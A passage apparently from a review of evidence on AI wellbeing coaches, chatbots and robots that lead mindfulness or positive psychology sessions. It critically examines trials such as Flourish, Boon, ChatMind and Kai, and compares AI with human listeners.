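Someone who has learned self-compassion can use it on a bad day without a phone. After a session of reassurance alone, a person may feel just as good but need another session next time. Reassurance can still be a useful start, since hearing a kind response may teach a person how to phrase one, though it doesn't always.

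*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, describes people who asked variations of the same question over 10 to more than 200 exchanges. Their worries included illness, relationships and religion. The chatbot answered consistently and often pointed out that they were seeking reassurance. Many agreed, then asked again. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* explains that each answer briefly relieves the anxiety, and that this relief strengthens the obsession. A fast, patient and agreeable chatbot makes it easy to keep asking. These are extreme cases, and most people who try a self-compassion chatbot probably won't end up this way. But they show that a person can receive many calming replies without learning to calm themselves.

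One experiment came close to separating the two. *Single online self-compassion writing intervention reduces anxiety* divided 98 people into three groups: one did self-compassion writing and got feedback from ChatGPT, one did the writing alone, and one was an active control. Self-compassion rose in both writing groups, but anxiety fell significantly only in the group with feedback. As before, a significant change in one group and not in another doesn't show that the feedback helped. If it did help, the writing may have taught self-compassion while the feedback provided reassurance.

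The questionnaires can't settle the matter. According to *Developing Self-Compassion in Healthcare Professionals Utilising a Brief Online Intervention*, the scale used with Vincent includes a question about whether people try to be patient with the parts of their personality they dislike. *Emotion-Focused Mobile App for Promoting Self-Compassion, Self-Protection, and Self-Criticism* reports that the Imperial scale includes the statement "when I'm going through a difficult time, I try to look after myself". Both scales rightly focus on how people treat themselves, but someone who opens ChatGPT whenever they feel bad could honestly agree that they try to look after themselves.

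The Compassionate Engagement and Action Scales would work somewhat better, because they measure self-compassion and compassion from other people separately. *Improvements in Compassion and Fears of Compassion throughout the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives a sample statement about compassion from others: "Others treat me with feelings of support, helpfulness and encouragement." Researchers could reword such statements to ask about the chatbot, then see whether people feel kinder to themselves or only better supported. A more direct test would be to take the chatbot away and ask people to respond in writing to a new setback.

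## AI wellbeing coaches tested in students and the general public

An AI wellbeing coach draws on many skills, whereas Vincent and the meditation apps each taught one. The coach might suggest a breathing exercise one day and calling a friend the next. Developers aim these coaches mostly at people who aren't in treatment, hoping to help before ordinary stress becomes a more serious problem. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one such app, Flourish, for six weeks with 486 undergraduates at three US institutions.

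### How Flourish works

The student starts by recording their mood. Sunnie, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini during the trial, then asks about it. If something good has happened, Sunnie encourages the student to savour it and perhaps tell someone. If the student is upset, Sunnie might help them name the emotion or see the situation differently.

Next, the app suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, listing three good things, walking outdoors or complimenting someone. Sunnie guides some activities in the chat, while others, such as a breathing exercise with music, an animation and a timer, involve no AI. Students earn badges for completing activities, and once a week the app summarises their moods to help them reflect and plan. The cycle repeats at the next check-in.

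Cachia and colleagues describe the design with the acronym STAR:

- **Science-based:** the activities come from psychological research.
- **Timely:** support fits the user's mood and situation at that moment.
- **Action-oriented:** users do something, rather than only talk about their thoughts and feelings.
- **Real-life-focused:** the app encourages contact with other people, not only with AI.

The last two principles set Flourish apart from a chatbot that mainly offers company. If a student feels left out, Sunnie is supposed to sympathise and then encourage them to do something like message a classmate. But the trial tested the whole app, so it can't show whether any of the four principles made a difference.

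### Results after six weeks

The trial ran in autumn 2024 at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College, a community college. The researchers randomly assigned students to a waitlist or to Flourish, which they were told to use at least two days a week. Students in both groups earned course or research credit for completing surveys.

Cachia and colleagues report that students used the app 3.49 days a week on average. But their figures for each two-week period work out to about 2.6 days a week, and only 43% of students kept up the recommended two days throughout. All usage figures come from numbers that students copied from the app into the surveys. The researchers describe typical use as roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week.

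The table gives the average scores at the start and at week 6. The p-values are for the difference between the two groups' changes.

| Outcome (possible scores) | Flourish | Waitlist | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect (0–36) | 18.93 → 19.38 | 18.48 → 17.21 | 0.020 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | 5.58 → 5.10 | 5.60 → 5.40 | 0.040 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | 5.64 → 6.11 | 5.61 → 5.68 | 0.032 |
| Closeness to the university (1–7) | 3.25 → 3.52 | 3.24 → 3.31 | 0.072 |
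| Resilience (6–30) | 18.67 → 19.31 | 19.04 → 18.73 | 0.036 |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | 15.23 → 14.99 | 15.41 → 13.67 | 0.037 |
| Flourishing (8–56) | 44.59 → 44.92 | 44.97 → 44.34 | 0.030 |
| Negative affect (0–36) | 12.84 → 12.29 | 13.35 → 12.85 | 0.933 |

The study measured "flourishing" with a questionnaire about purpose, engagement and supportive relationships. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic abilities. The abstract lists closeness to the community among the significant benefits, but that result narrowly missed significance. The other benefits were only just significant, and none would remain so after a simple correction for the number of outcomes.

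The largest effect was on positive affect, with a d of 0.23 at week 4 and 0.33 at week 6. These figures compare the groups' scores at those weeks, and the Flourish group had started slightly ahead. Comparing how much each group changed gives approximate week 6 d values of 0.26 for positive affect, 0.25 for mindfulness, 0.21 for resilience, 0.19 for belonging, 0.17 for loneliness and 0.15 for flourishing. These effects are small, though perhaps respectable for a few minutes' use a week.

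The paper's standardised coefficients (β) look far smaller, at 0.03 to 0.05, partly because they show roughly how many standard deviations further apart the groups moved in each two-week step, rather than over the whole trial. They also seem to reflect only half the gap between the groups. The model's coefficient for positive affect at week 6 is 1.09, while the group averages differ by 2.17 points.

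### Feeling better and not getting worse

Cachia and colleagues distinguish "boosting", where people improve, from "buffering", where they avoid a decline seen in the control group. Belonging rose among Flourish users and hardly changed on the waitlist, which is an example of boosting. Mindfulness showed buffering, since Flourish users ended the six weeks about as mindful as they had started, while the waitlist group's score fell by 1.74 points.

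Flourish mostly prevented a decline in positive affect. The two groups' changes differed by 1.72 points, of which 1.27 came from the waitlist group's decline. Results varied across the three parts of the questionnaire. Flourish users became calmer. They stayed about as happy, cheerful and pleased as before, while the waitlist group declined. The app had no significant effect on how energetic they felt.

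Preventing a decline is a benefit if the waitlist group shows what would otherwise have happened. That's plausible because midterms and deadlines came during the trial, although students who knew they were waiting may also have rated themselves lower. If the app works by protecting people from stress, it might show little effect in an easier part of the year, and an individual user may not notice any benefit.

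The researchers suspect that loneliness fell because Flourish encouraged students to connect with people, but they didn't report how often students did so. Chatbots have failed to reduce loneliness in some other trials. When asked afterwards about using the app, 22% of students credited the chatbot with helping them, 8% the activities and 1% the weekly summaries. Students brought these up unprompted, so the low figures don't mean the activities were useless. Still, the figures give little support to the researchers' explanation.

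Two of the researchers, Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao, are employees and board members of Flourish Science, which developed the app. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declare no conflicts of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data and code, so other researchers can check the analysis.

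### A waitlist group that caught up

The Flourish trial ended at six weeks, so it can't show whether the benefits lasted. Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, followed up with participants after their program ended. They randomly assigned 285 adults in Hong Kong to a waitlist or to Boon, a rule-based, Cantonese-speaking chatbot. Boon offered a 10-to-15-minute conversation each day for ten days, on topics such as anger, stress and personal values. Users picked their replies from preset options. Some conversations included breathing, mindfulness or muscle-relaxation exercises.

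After ten days, the chatbot group's average mindfulness score had risen from 4.05 to 4.31 (within-group d = 0.37), while the waitlist group's had risen from 4.18 to 4.21. The chatbot group improved significantly more, but it had started lower, so the groups' scores on day ten did not differ significantly (p = 0.30). At the follow-up, both groups averaged 4.34, even though the waitlist group had not used the chatbot.

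Wellbeing followed a similar course, rising by about half a point on a ten-point scale in both groups between the second and third surveys. Tong and colleagues suggest that people on the waitlist may have found other help. But the chatbot group improved too, so something that affected everyone, such as the time of year, seems at least as likely. Without a waitlist for comparison, the researchers might have credited Boon with a wellbeing gain of d = 0.51.

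Two details make the later results harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues call the last survey a one-month follow-up, but their methods section puts it on day 21, only ten days after the previous one. By then, 38 of the 140 people in the chatbot group had dropped out, compared with 13 of the 145 on the waitlist. Those who left had started out more depressed and anxious than those who stayed. The statistical model allows for missing scores, but it can't fully correct for the uneven dropout.

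Reminders may have helped people complete more conversations. Chatbot users who got daily email reminders completed an average of 7.9 of the ten conversations, compared with 5.1 for those who didn't. A coding error prevented the researchers from assigning reminders at random, so they sent reminders to everyone recruited in the second round, which may have differed from the first in other ways.

### A therapy chatbot against ordinary ChatGPT

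Neither of these trials could show whether people needed a specialised coach. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in a Czech-led trial with 147 English-speaking adults. One group used ChatMind, a generative chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, which asks about the person's problem and what they hope for, then helps them find a small step that would improve things. A second group talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. Both groups were supposed to have three conversations a week for three weeks. A third group only filled in the surveys.

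The three groups did not differ significantly on anxiety, wellbeing or a scale that includes how far depression interferes with daily life. The exception was the PHQ-9, a nine-question measure of depressive symptoms. Scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind (d = 0.47) and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44) than in the survey-only group. Both differences are below the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest clinically important improvement. ChatMind's result remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but only narrowly (p = 0.046, one-tailed). The ChatGPT result was exploratory and was not corrected for multiple tests.

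ChatMind and ChatGPT did not differ significantly on any outcome. On the PHQ-9, the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations in ChatMind's favour, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's favour. The trial was too small to show that the two are equally good.

ChatGPT users were also more likely to complete all nine conversations (62%, compared with 39% of ChatMind users). Kuta and colleagues suggest that the fixed session format and the promo code needed to get into ChatMind put some people off. Among people who completed the study as intended, ChatGPT came out slightly ahead on depression, but the difference was again not significant.

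Only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, according to the paper's text, and one of its tables implies even fewer. Most participants were favourable towards AI from the start. Some came through VOS, a wellbeing app from the same parent company as ChatMind. The participants' enthusiasm may have raised the results for both chatbots, but it doesn't obviously explain why those results were so similar.

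### An AI coach against group therapy

The largest of these trials, reported by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage and combines open conversation with morning and evening check-ins, mindfulness and exercises from several kinds of therapy. Licensed psychologists led the therapy groups, which met for 90 minutes a week over the same 12 weeks as the Kai program, according to Dolan (2026) in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*.

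Kai did better than group therapy on anxiety, by 2.17 points on a 21-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67), and on wellbeing, by 5.72 points out of 100 (2.71 to 8.73). It did better than the waitlist by 2.15 points on anxiety, 1.99 on depression and 9.16 on wellbeing. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the groups.

The abstract describes a "greater anxiety reduction" with Kai than with group therapy, but anxiety rose in the therapy groups. A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), reports averages for 977 students in what appears to be the same trial. Average anxiety rose from 7.47 to 8.65 with group therapy and from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waitlist, and fell from 7.22 to 6.31 with Kai. As with Flourish, more than half of the advantage came from the comparison groups getting worse. Anat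 Shoshani told Dolan that the study took place during a long period of national stress and regional instability.

Group therapy did no better than the waitlist on anxiety, so it was a weak comparison for Kai on that measure. It did beat the waitlist on depression, where Kai's advantage over group therapy was only 0.65 points and not significant by the researchers' own stricter standard. Poor attendance doesn't explain the anxiety result, since students went to an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions. Shoshani's explanation is that anxiety often builds up late at night or just before a difficult conversation, when Kai is available and a weekly group isn't. Kai also tailored its exercises to each student, while the groups followed a shared plan. The trial can't separate these advantages from the effect of talking to an AI.

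It's also hard to say which group got more help. The second paper estimates that students spent 82 minutes a week with Kai, about as long as one therapy session, but the researchers seem to have inferred this from how much students wrote rather than measured it. The figure is exactly the average number of words students wrote divided by 20, and the paper's time estimates for its subgroups follow the same formula.

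Kai's benefits lasted longer than those in the other trials. Three months after the program ended, its users still had less anxiety and higher wellbeing than both other groups, although only 629 of the 977 students answered that survey. By contrast, the average wellbeing gain in Gordon and colleagues' analysis had faded by then.

Lonelier students benefited more. Compared with the waitlist, Kai reduced anxiety by about 2.9 points in students with high loneliness and 1.1 points in those with low loneliness. The loneliest students also wrote about twice as much to Kai. Shoshani and colleagues think they improved more because they used it more, but this analysis wasn't planned, and students may also have kept writing because they already felt better. The same uncertainty applies to the original paper's finding that students who felt a stronger bond with Kai improved more. Dolan reports that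 Kai users also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, perhaps because they no longer needed it or because Kai had taken its place.

Shoshani, the lead author, is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the chatbot. The team registered the trial on 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began, although the second paper calls it preregistered. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*, describes a second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy. Individual therapy would be a tougher comparison if it reduces anxiety, which the groups did not.

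### Wellbeing and symptoms

The next table puts the four trials on a common scale. Each figure is the change in the program group minus the change in a group given a waitlist or surveys alone, divided by the spread of scores at the start. Positive numbers mean improvement. The figures for ChatMind and ChatGPT are from Kuta and colleagues, and the others are rough calculations from published averages.

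| Program | Time from start | Wellbeing | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | 6 weeks | 0.15 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Boon | 10 days | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Boon | 21 days | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| ChatMind | 3 weeks | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Kai | 12 weeks | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Only Kai's effect on wellbeing exceeds the averages Gordon and colleagues found for digital programs compared with inactive controls. The wellbeing questionnaires differ, though. Flourish's covers purpose and relationships, which probably change slowly, and Flourish had a larger effect on positive affect than on this wellbeing score.

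Flourish improved positive emotions but did not reduce distress. ChatMind and ChatGPT reduced depressive symptoms without clearly improving wellbeing, which is closer to what earlier research found. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, cites a pooled analysis in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.61 standard deviations but had small or non-significant effects on anxiety, stress and wellbeing.

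Cachia and colleagues suggest that Flourish didn't reduce symptoms partly because its users weren't a clinical group and had little room to improve. That may be true of their students, but starting distress doesn't explain the differences among the other trials. Participants in the Hong Kong trial of Boon, who weren't selected for distress, began with an average depression score of about 7.5, close to the 7.9 average in the Kai trial, which admitted only distressed students. Yet Kai had a lasting effect, while Boon had a brief one at most. Kai's program was much longer and could respond to what people wrote.

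What people talked about may matter too. Flourish steers users towards gratitude, savouring and contact with friends, while people in both chatbot groups of the ChatMind trial talked about their problems. The difference between the trials' results could also be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for ChatMind's effect on wellbeing runs from −0.26 to 0.51, which easily includes gains as large as those from Flourish.

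### The case for purpose-built coaches

The trials give fairly good evidence that a purpose-built coach can help more than no program, at least for a few weeks, but no good evidence that it helps more than a general chatbot. Only Kuta and colleagues made that comparison, and ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind. The Flourish and Kai results might reflect years of careful design, or students might get the same results from any capable chatbot that reminded them to use it.

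Safety may be a stronger argument for a dedicated coach. Flourish scans conversations for signs of a crisis, shows helplines and flags risky messages for trained staff to review. Licensed clinicians review alerts from Kai and can contact the user. Kuta and colleagues relied on ChatGPT's built-in safeguards for the people who used it. They reported no safety incidents with either chatbot, but dangerous replies could be too rare to appear among 104 people in three weeks.

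## Robots that lead mindfulness and positive psychology sessions

Some researchers hope that people will pay more attention to a coach that sits in the room, turns towards them and nods. Since about 2020 they have put robots in dormitories, offices and a café to lead mindfulness sessions and positive psychology exercises, which focus on things such as personal strengths and reasons for gratitude. People usually like the robots and feel calmer after a session. But few of the studies had a control group, and in some of them a human did the talking.

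### A human teacher speaking through a robot

In *Creating a Robot Coach for Mindfulness and Wellbeing*, Bodala, Churamani and Gunes (2020) randomly assigned 18 staff and students at the University of Cambridge to learn mindfulness from either an experienced teacher or Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. Both groups had one 40-minute session a week for five weeks.

The same teacher taught both groups. During the robot sessions, the teacher sat in another room and wore a headset that showed the view from Pepper's forehead. Software tracked the teacher's head and upper body and moved the robot to match. The teacher talked with participants through a speaker hidden behind Pepper, so the voice seemed to come from the robot. Because a person spoke every word, the study can't show whether AI can teach mindfulness.

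Participants gave the human teacher average ratings above 4 out of 5 in every session. Their ratings of the robot's movement and conversation rose over the five weeks, so they seem to have grown used to it rather than bored with it. According to *Teleoperated Robot Coaching for Mindfulness Training* (2021), a later paper on the study, the human still scored significantly higher than the robot on likeability, perceived intelligence and "animacy" (how alive the coach seemed).

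The gap in perceived intelligence is surprising because the same person was thinking and speaking in both groups. The robot probably didn't convey everything the teacher did. Pepper's face doesn't move, and the software limited its head to a few fixed positions. In interviews, participants said they preferred a robot that could keep eye contact and move in time with its speech. Bodala and colleagues link the teacher's high ratings to qualities such as compassion and long experience, but the same teacher also led the robot group. The groups also differed in gender, as seven of the nine people with the human teacher were women, compared with three of the nine with the robot.

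Both groups felt calmer and more relaxed at the end of sessions than at the start. Bodala and colleagues tested each group separately, so their results don't show whether one kind of session was more relaxing.

Robotics researchers often use hidden operators, a method called "Wizard of Oz", to try out a robot before they can build the software, but other people's summaries of the results can leave the operators out. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomised 73 lonely older people in and around Tokyo to a control group or to four weeks with BOCCO emo, a small robot through which they talked with human operators and relatives. A later analysis, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, calls the robot "operator-mediated". But *The impact of encouraging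 utterances* lists the trial among studies of social robots and credits it with reducing loneliness, without mentioning the operators at that point. An obvious explanation for any such benefit is that the participants were talking with other people through the robot.

The robot is sometimes virtual. In *Synchrony, Affect, and Perceived Autonomy in Virtual Robot-Facilitated Anxiety Support Groups* (2026), 96 people joined support groups led by an animated robot on Microsoft Teams. A hidden operator chose when the robot spoke, nodded or chuckled.

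### Robots that followed a script

*A Brief Wellbeing Training Session Delivered by a Humanoid Social Robot* (Robinson, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) tested a Pepper robot that worked without an operator. The randomised trial had 230 participants, mostly university students, who each spent about ten minutes alone with the robot. Pepper explained mindfulness to 106 of them, guided them through a minute of mindful breathing and then showed a timer while they practised for another minute. It talked about itself to the other 124 and asked how they had travelled there, what pet they would like and which season they preferred.

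People in both groups felt more relaxed, content and focused afterwards, and their improvements did not differ significantly between groups. By a rough calculation from the published averages, relaxation rose by 1.1 points out of 10 after the breathing exercise and 0.8 after the small talk. The difference is a d of about 0.16, so a small benefit of the breathing exercise over small talk could have gone undetected.

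Two minutes of breathing is very little practice. Robinson and colleagues suggest that people may have relaxed just because they got over their initial uncertainty about the robot. The study had no group that sat quietly in the room alone, so it's hard to know whether Pepper helped at all. Among people with low distress, contentment rose more after the breathing exercise than after the small talk (p = 0.039), but this was one of many comparisons. The researchers also excluded nine people for giving the robot extreme ratings.

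People rated their likelihood of using the exercise again at 7.6 out of 10, but the trial had no follow-up to check whether they did. Robinson later registered another trial with ANZCTR, *A 4-Week Digital Mindfulness-Based Program to Support Well-being*, which would compare people who start immediately with people who start two weeks later. Participants would meet Pepper only once, for half an hour, and get the rest of the program by email. The registry entry lists no results.

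In a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jeong, Alghowinem and colleagues put Jibo, a small tabletop robot, in students' dormitory rooms (*A Robotic Positive Psychology Coach to Improve College Students' Wellbeing*, 2020). Jibo led seven sessions of three to six minutes, in which students identified their strengths, wrote down three good things, wrote a letter of gratitude or practised savouring a pleasant moment. The 35 students who finished took 12 days on average. Their wellbeing scores rose from 21.3 to 26.0, and their mood improved.

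The rise in wellbeing equals about 1.8 standard deviations of the starting scores, which is enormous for less than an hour of exercises. There was no control group, and several other things could have contributed:

- Seven of the 42 students who enrolled dropped out. The robot may have suited them less.
- Students may have volunteered when they felt unusually low and then recovered anyway. The 21 students in the more neurotic, less conscientious group started lower and gained 5.2 points, compared with 3.8 for the rest. Recovery of this kind would produce that pattern, though the difference wasn't significant.
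- Students knew that the robot was supposed to improve their wellbeing, which may have influenced their answers.
- The exercises might have worked just as well on paper.
- Jibo also played music, danced, told jokes and offered games. Students may have benefited from the entertainment or the company.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the improvement to the robot. They point out that students' wellbeing usually falls as a term goes on, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the improvement. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

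In interviews, 22 of the 35 students said they appreciated the robot's company. Twelve were uncomfortable with it starting interactions or with its cameras and microphones. Jibo turned towards sounds and movement, and one student disliked having a camera in the room while changing clothes. The researchers had explained that the system recorded only during sessions, but this didn't reassure everyone.

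A Cambridge team then tested robots in a workplace. For four weeks, 26 employees of a technology company did positive psychology exercises with either Misty, a toy-like robot, or QTrobot, a child-like humanoid 90 centimetres tall. Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes (2023) describe this earlier study in *VITA* and say that the robot's form may have affected how people perceived it. They think the robots' simple skills were a better match for Misty's toy-like form. If so, a more humanlike body can be a disadvantage because it leads people to expect better conversation than the robot can manage. Wellbeing did not improve significantly. People did not feel understood, and a session typically had 15 to 20 awkward moments of about ten seconds each, such as the robot interrupting.

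The same two robots led group meditation in *Robotic Coaches Delivering Group Mindfulness Practice at a Public Cafe* (2023). Four people took part with Misty over four weeks and three with QTrobot over three weeks. According to the summary in *Appropriateness of LLM-equipped Robotic Well-being Coach Language in the Workplace* (2024), participants found the robot useful as a guiding voice and something to focus on, but wanted it to be more responsive. The groups were useful for finding practical problems but far too small to show whether the sessions improved wellbeing.

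*The effect of robot-guided meditation on intra-brain EEG phase synchronization* (Yoon, Alimardani and Hiraki, 2021) compared brain activity in people meditating with a robot and people listening to the robot give a lecture. The study used electrodes on the scalp to measure how closely the timing of brain waves matched across different parts of the scalp. In the beta band (roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second), this synchrony was lower in the meditation group. Earlier research had found lower beta synchrony in experienced meditators and linked it to reduced cognitive processing.

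The result suggests that the meditators weren't processing the robot's words as people process a lecture. But the lecture may have raised beta synchrony, rather than the meditation lowering it. Even if meditation did lower it, a pattern that accompanies mindfulness in experts could have another cause in beginners, such as resting. The study can't show that the robot made a difference, because nobody meditated with a recording or a human teacher. Lower beta synchrony is also not a benefit in itself, because people could have it without feeling any better the next day.

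Before language models were capable enough to help, researchers tried to make robots more responsive by having them read people's facial expressions. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises*, Axelsson, Churamani and colleagues (2022) had 20 people talk to the robot Pepper in three rounds. In one round Pepper followed a fixed script, in another it adapted its replies to the person's facial expressions, and in the third it also learned how each person showed emotion. People preferred the third version on most measures but still thought the robot's skills needed improvement.

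### Robots run by language models

Spitale and colleagues' VITA system connected QTrobot to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which supplied the robot's words. The robot might ask someone to describe a good memory from the past week. Other software then used the person's facial expressions and the length of their answers to choose whether to summarise, ask a follow-up question or move on to another memory.

Seventeen employees of a technology company had four weekly sessions of about ten minutes with a robot. Their scores improved significantly on four of the six parts of a wellbeing questionnaire. The median rose from 5 to 13 for personal growth and from 7 to 14 for purpose in life. Spitale and colleagues conclude that the robot can improve wellbeing in the long term, but they had no control group and four weeks isn't very long. The scoring also needs checking before anyone relies on these figures, because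 it would be very surprising if 40 minutes of conversation doubled people's sense of purpose, especially as the study excluded anyone with more than mild anxiety or depression.

The conversations went better than in the earlier workplace study. The robot's software detected no awkward moments, but it must have missed some, because employees complained of interruptions and slow replies. After watching five clips, the researchers estimated about three such moments per session, each lasting about three seconds. Many employees felt that the robot had listened to them and understood the content of what they said, but one found "no real empathy".

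Some newer robots use models that process speech directly, which may help with tone of voice. In *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025), people who rated such a robot after 11 sessions gave it an average of 6.09 out of 7 for how comfortable they felt sharing emotions, but only 4.82 for how well it adapted to their tone and emotion. The researchers compared these ratings with the midpoint of the scale rather than with another coach. Shah and Mukhanov (2026) argue in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* that much of the evidence on robots and conversational agents for wellbeing relies on self-reports or short encounters with researchers involved.

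Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, report a better-controlled study, though of therapy exercises rather than mindfulness. Over 15 days, 38 university students practised questioning distressing thoughts and finding ways to cope with problems. Some used Blossom, a soft robot with a crocheted cover that cost about $450 to build. Others used a text chatbot or an online worksheet. The robot and the chatbot both ran on GPT-3.5, and students in all three groups typed their answers. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the last seven.

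| | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Average fall in distress over 15 days | 8.8 points | 1.7 points | 17.8 points |
| Compulsory days on which anxiety fell significantly during the session | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Anxiety after a session, adjusted for anxiety before it | 6.3 points lower than worksheet | 6.7 points lower than worksheet | (baseline) |
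| Optional days used, out of 7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

The figure of 1.7 for the chatbot was calculated from the published confidence interval. The paper says students were "assigned" to the groups but doesn't say whether the assignment was random.

Distress fell most among people who used the plain worksheet. Kian and colleagues stress that distress fell significantly with the robot and the worksheet but not with the chatbot. As with the two versions of Vincent, this doesn't show that the robot worked better than the chatbot. A direct comparison, calculated from the published statistics, puts the robot about 7 points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −8 to 22. The chatbot users also started less distressed (53.5 points, compared with 67.4 for the robot users), so they had less room to improve.

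The same problem affects the count of days on which anxiety fell. Before their first session, robot users averaged 66.4 on the anxiety questionnaire and chatbot users averaged 46.8. Some robot users later said they had been nervous about using the robot. After the researchers adjusted for anxiety before each session, the robot and the chatbot were almost equal, and both did better than the worksheet.

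The worksheet did worst on anxiety after a session and best on distress over two weeks. Kian and colleagues suggest this is because worksheets take more thought and are less enjoyable, but teach lasting skills. With so few students, though, the pattern could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so a current model might do better.

### Does the body help?

Kian and colleagues' robot had a body and read its replies aloud, while their chatbot only displayed text. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these two differences, so any advantage of the robot might come from its voice, which a phone could provide for free.

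The robot did seem to change how people talked. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025) analysed the transcripts of 26 students, apparently the same robot and chatbot users. Trained students marked each reply that revealed significant opinions, judgements or emotions. The share of such replies rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last with the robot, but fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. Active engagement with the exercises also rose with the robot and fell with the chatbot. This time the researchers directly compared the changes in the robot group with those in the chatbot group, and both differences were significant (p = 0.01 and 0.03).

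Opening up can be an important part of therapy, but there's no good evidence that the robot users' distress fell more than the chatbot users'. The robot users also didn't practise more in the optional week, although some said that seeing the robot on their desk reminded them to. Several chatbot users missed having a social connection, and one said, "There is nobody there. It's just a bot." In interviews, robot users were more forgiving of the language model's faults.

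*Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT*, which tested adding social robots to online cognitive behavioural therapy, also found greater satisfaction without a significant improvement in loneliness, measured in the first of its two studies, or depressive symptoms, measured in the second. People with a robot did keep to the program better and had a stronger working alliance. The intervention had only three sessions, and the robot group had little room to improve because it started with fewer mood problems than the control group.

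Robots have done better in some studies of lonely older people. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone. Loneliness and depression improved more in the 30 who had an AI care robot than in the 30 controls. The review also covers a robot called Hyodol, whose users had no significant reduction in loneliness or depression. The two-month study tested the robot's body, voice, conversation and daily routine together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

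In *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026), students found Blossom's movements engaging, but its constant motion and motor noise could be distracting, which would be a particular nuisance during meditation. The researchers made its swivelling gentler and let users adjust how much it moved. Participants also wanted to pet or hold the robot. A phone can't offer touch in the same way, but none of the mindfulness studies tested whether touch helps.

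To isolate the effect of a robot's body, researchers would need to use the same language model, instructions and voice in a robot and in a phone or speaker, then measure wellbeing weeks later. None of these studies did that. *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026) comes close in design, because each student used a Pepper robot, an Amazon Echo Dot smart speaker and a laptop. But the students tried all three within about an hour, to find information or talk something through, so the study couldn't measure lasting effects on wellbeing. Spitale and colleagues mention a mindfulness experiment by Shi and colleagues that did vary physical embodiment, but it measured how good people thought the voices were.

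How a robot behaves can matter even when its body stays the same. Spitale and colleagues also describe a later study by Jeong's group that compared a robot acting as an assistant, a coach or a companion. The companion was the most effective at building a working alliance. A phone app could use the same companionable manner, so this result isn't evidence that a body helps. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots* raises the possibility that better conversation will change how much the body matters. The early scripted robots had to make up for poor conversation with charm, but a current language model can hold a good conversation through an ordinary phone.

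## AI compared with a human listener

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human listeners in live conversation and looked at what happens when people don't get the listener they wanted. They recruited 1,951 people online for three studies.

### Five minutes with a listener

Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month, good or bad, and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Study 1 ended there. In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner of either kind, regardless of their choice, and told them which it was. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in Study 2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Study 3.

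Most people chose the AI (76%, 70% and 63% in the three studies). They expected a human to be about as supportive as the AI but much more judgmental (d = 1.17). Those who chose a human expected the human to be much more supportive than the AI (d = 1.40) and no different in judgment.

The human listeners were other participants, with no training. Like the AI, they were told to be supportive, acknowledge feelings and ask open questions. But they had to type, and their messages averaged 15 words, against the AI's 57. A trained counsellor might have done better, since empathic communication is a learnable skill, as *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) points out. A friend who knew the background might also have done better.

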